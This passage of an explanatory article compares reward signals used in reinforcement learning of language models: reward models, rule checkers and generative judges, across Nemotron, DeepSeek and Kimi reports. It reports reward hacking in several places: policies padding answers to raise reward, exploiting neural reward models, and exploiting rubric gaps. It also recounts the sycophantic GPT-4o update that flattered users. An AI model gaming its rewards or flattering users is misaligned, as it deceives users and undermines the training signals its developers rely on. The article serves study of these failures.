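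This stage made the 8-billion-parameter model better at maths and programming, even though it included no prompts from either subject. The model's AIME 2025 score rose from 72.8% to 75.0%, and its score on LiveCodeBench v6, a programming test, rose from 56.7% to 67.2%. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to less repetition and padding, which lets the model do more useful reasoning within its length limit.

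### Larger reward models and longer answers

Wang and colleagues also report that larger reward models handle unfamiliar answers from the policy better. Their best evidence is a comparison of reward models they trained with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They used each one to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy by the same method, then tested the policies on ArenaHard, where a language model judges answers to difficult user requests. The largest reward model produced the best policy once the scoring corrected for style. It also gave about 3% higher accuracy on AIME 2025 than the smallest.

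When trained with the smallest reward model, the policy raised its reward largely by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with the largest. This fits the claim about unfamiliar answers, but the larger reward models were also more accurate on RewardBench, so they may just have been better at scoring answers in general. To distinguish between these explanations, the team would have had to measure each reward model's accuracy on answers from before and after training.

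The team found ways to keep the 7-billion-parameter reward model usable for longer. All three runs in this table penalised the policy for moving away from its starting point, and the scores come from the best version before any collapse:

| Method | Step | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, corrected for style | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every token counts equally | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6% |
| Every answer counts equally | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2% |
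| The same, with rewards limited to between −1 and 1 | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2% |

Limiting the rewards allowed 400 more training steps and raised the ordinary ArenaHard score by 2.1 points, but the style-corrected score fell by 0.8 points and AIME accuracy by 2.0. The extra training seems to have improved style more than content, although each result may come from only one run. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model and a different policy, the team could drop all of these measures without lowering the scores.

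A reward model can also give an unfamiliar input a suitable score by luck. The reward model normally receives only the policy's final answer, without the reasoning before it. If the policy never finishes reasoning, the reward model receives the unfinished reasoning instead. It wasn't trained on such text and usually scores it low, which discourages the policy from rambling.

### When a reward model and a checker disagree

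The helpfulness stage made the 8-billion-parameter model worse at following precise instructions. Its score fell from 70.8% to 50.1% on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reward model rewarded qualities that conflict with strict constraints. The next stage, which used a program to check the constraints, raised the score to 90.4%.

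A checker has blind spots too. If the prompt asks for a summary of at most 300 words, a badly written summary earns full marks as long as it is short enough. In early experiments, rewarding constraints alone made the policy's answers worse by the standard of human preference. For models that always reason before answering, the team therefore combined the two signals:

reward = 1 + σ(z) if the answer obeys every constraint, and 0 otherwise

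Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the reward model's score exceeds the average for that prompt's answers. An answer that follows the rules gets a reward of about 1.73 if its score is one standard deviation above the average, and about 1.27 if it is one below. An answer that breaks the rules gets zero, however highly the reward model scores it, so the reward model's errors can affect only the order of answers that follow the rules. With this reward, the 14-billion-parameter model's IFEval score rose from 56.2% to 81.3%, while its ArenaHard score fell from 93.1 to 90.2.

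### Why DeepSeek-R1 used rules for reasoning

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had divided its rewards in a similar way for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025. Rules checked maths answers against a reference, and tests checked programs. In its technical report, the team explains that it avoided neural reward models for reasoning because a policy can learn to exploit them in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them would have required more computation and complicated the process. It still used reward models for general prompts, where no simple rule can decide whether an answer is helpful or harmless.

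The version of the report that *Nature* published in September 2025 adds that the team used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead the model to exploit them. NVIDIA's helpfulness stage ran for about 800 steps with its 72-billion-parameter reward model, so 400 steps is not a general limit.

### A new mix of rewards that passed its tests

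On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

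OpenAI's update did well in offline evaluations and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and it released the update. User ratings reflect a different standard from the main reward, since people may approve of an answer because it agrees with them. A trial that measures whether users like the model can't detect this problem, because it relies on much the same standard as the ratings.

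OpenAI did not publish how it weighted the reward signals, or results from a training run without the new signal, so its account of the cause is a plausible diagnosis rather than an experimental result. The account shows that checking each reward separately is not enough, because the policy learns from all of them combined.

### How recent models divide the work

Four reports from 2026 show how developers choose rewards. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report*, from Moonshot, and *DeepSeek-V4* cover models with about a trillion parameters or more. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* cover smaller models from NVIDIA. The table also includes the first Nemotron-Cascade for comparison. A dash means the report describes no such use.

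| Model | Rules, references or tests | Scalar reward model | Generative judge | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade, December 2025 | Maths, contest code, explicit instructions | General helpfulness | Software repairs, compared with a known fix | Filters maths problems |
| Kimi K2.5, February 2026 | Reasoning and agent tasks with checkable results | – | General tasks, and the quality of agents' work | – |
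| Nemotron-Cascade 2, March 2026 | Explicit instructions, contest code, software tasks with tests | – | Chat, questions on long documents, software repairs without tests | – |
| DeepSeek-V4, June 2026 | Tasks that are easy to verify | Dropped | Other tasks, using rubrics | – |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super, October 2026 | Code, questions about video | – | Maths and science answers, chat using rubrics | Checks generated finance questions |

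All five use different signals for different prompts, and the choice depends less on the subject than on whether someone can check the result. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, for instance, tests score a software repair if the program can be run, and a language model scores it if not. A prompt can also get more than one signal. Moonshot adds a generative judge's assessment to the verified rewards of its coding and search agents, to cover qualities such as the right amount of detail.

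None of the five lists a majority vote among its rewards. Developers use agreement between answers earlier, to clean their data. For Nemotron-Cascade, the earlier model DeepSeek-R1 tried each maths problem up to eight times, and the team kept only the problems on which most attempts gave the listed answer. A majority vote adds little as a reward once a problem has a trusted answer.

### From scalar models to generative judges

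All four of the 2026 models use generative judges for chat or other general tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* goes furthest by using the policy itself as the judge and training it with reinforcement learning to judge as well as to answer. The report calls the resulting scores highly robust and says the method needs few human annotations, but gives no figures comparing the method with a scalar reward model.

Training the judge alongside the policy may help it keep up with the policy's changing answers, which a fixed reward model can't do. But the judge may also make the same mistakes as the policy, as a vote among the policy's answers does.

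Rubrics don't remove the risk of exploitation either. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways they fail. In the first, the judge applies the rubric wrongly. In the second, strong judges apply it correctly but prefer an answer that equally strong judges rate worse overall when judging without the rubric. A better judge would reduce only the first problem. The second arises because the rubric leaves something out, which a policy can learn to exploit.

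Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics to make this harder. NVIDIA instead changed what the judge compares. For Nemotron-Cascade 2, the judge compared every pair among 16 answers to a prompt, which takes 120 comparisons. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, the judge compared each answer with one fixed answer from another developer's model, which takes 16, and averaged the scores for each criterion.

NVIDIA changed more than the reward model between its two Cascade models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of a generative judge. Training with a scalar reward model lowered the first model's IFEval score by about 20 points, while *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reports that training with a generative judge had a negligible effect on instruction following. But the first model's helpfulness stage ran for about 800 steps with no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and the second's ran for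 about 30 steps with one. A scalar reward model might also have done little harm in 30 steps.

### What the reports do not measure

Uncontrolled results, such as those on the order of training stages, may carry over very little to other models. In December 2025, Wang and colleagues reported that training on explicit instructions before helpfulness gave much worse results than the reverse. Three months later, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* put explicit instructions first, explaining that the best order depends on the model and its data. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) placed training on human preferences after its other reinforcement learning stages, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* combined it with verifiable rewards in a single stage. Each choice may have suited its model, but a reader can't derive a general rule from them.

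Few reports compare signals on the same prompts. In one exception, a small experiment on software repair, Wang and colleagues rewarded a 14-billion-parameter model for writing fixes similar to a human's. They measured similarity either by matching text or by using a language model. The share of problems solved rose from 38.8% to 41.2% with text matching and to 42.3% with the language model. When they also reshaped the rewards, the gap between the two methods shrank to half a percentage point. With differences this small, a developer might reasonably choose the cheaper signal, but most reports don't provide the figures needed to decide.

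*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) similarly complains that most published training recipes mix many datasets, so readers can't tell what each one contributes. It reports separate training runs on five datasets, with a 95% interval for each gain. Nobody has published the equivalent for reward signals in a full-scale recipe, and the final training stages of recent models make each signal's contribution harder to work out afterwards. DeepSeek, for example, trained more than ten specialist models and then taught a single model to imitate them all, so a benchmark score for the final model can't be traced to one reward.

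Developers also choose which failures to describe. For most of the failures in its reports, NVIDIA also describes the remedy it adopted. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update after users had noticed the problem, and a company that caught a similar failure before release might never disclose it. The number of published collapses therefore can't be used to estimate how often reward models fail, and a model may have gone through several even if its report mentions none.

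Nemotron 3.5 Super's developers could do a basic comparison of self-consistency votes and reward model scores with little extra work, because they already sample 16 answers to each prompt in reinforcement learning. On prompts with known answers, they could count the votes among those samples, score the same samples with a reward model, and publish how often each signal matched the checker's result as training went on.
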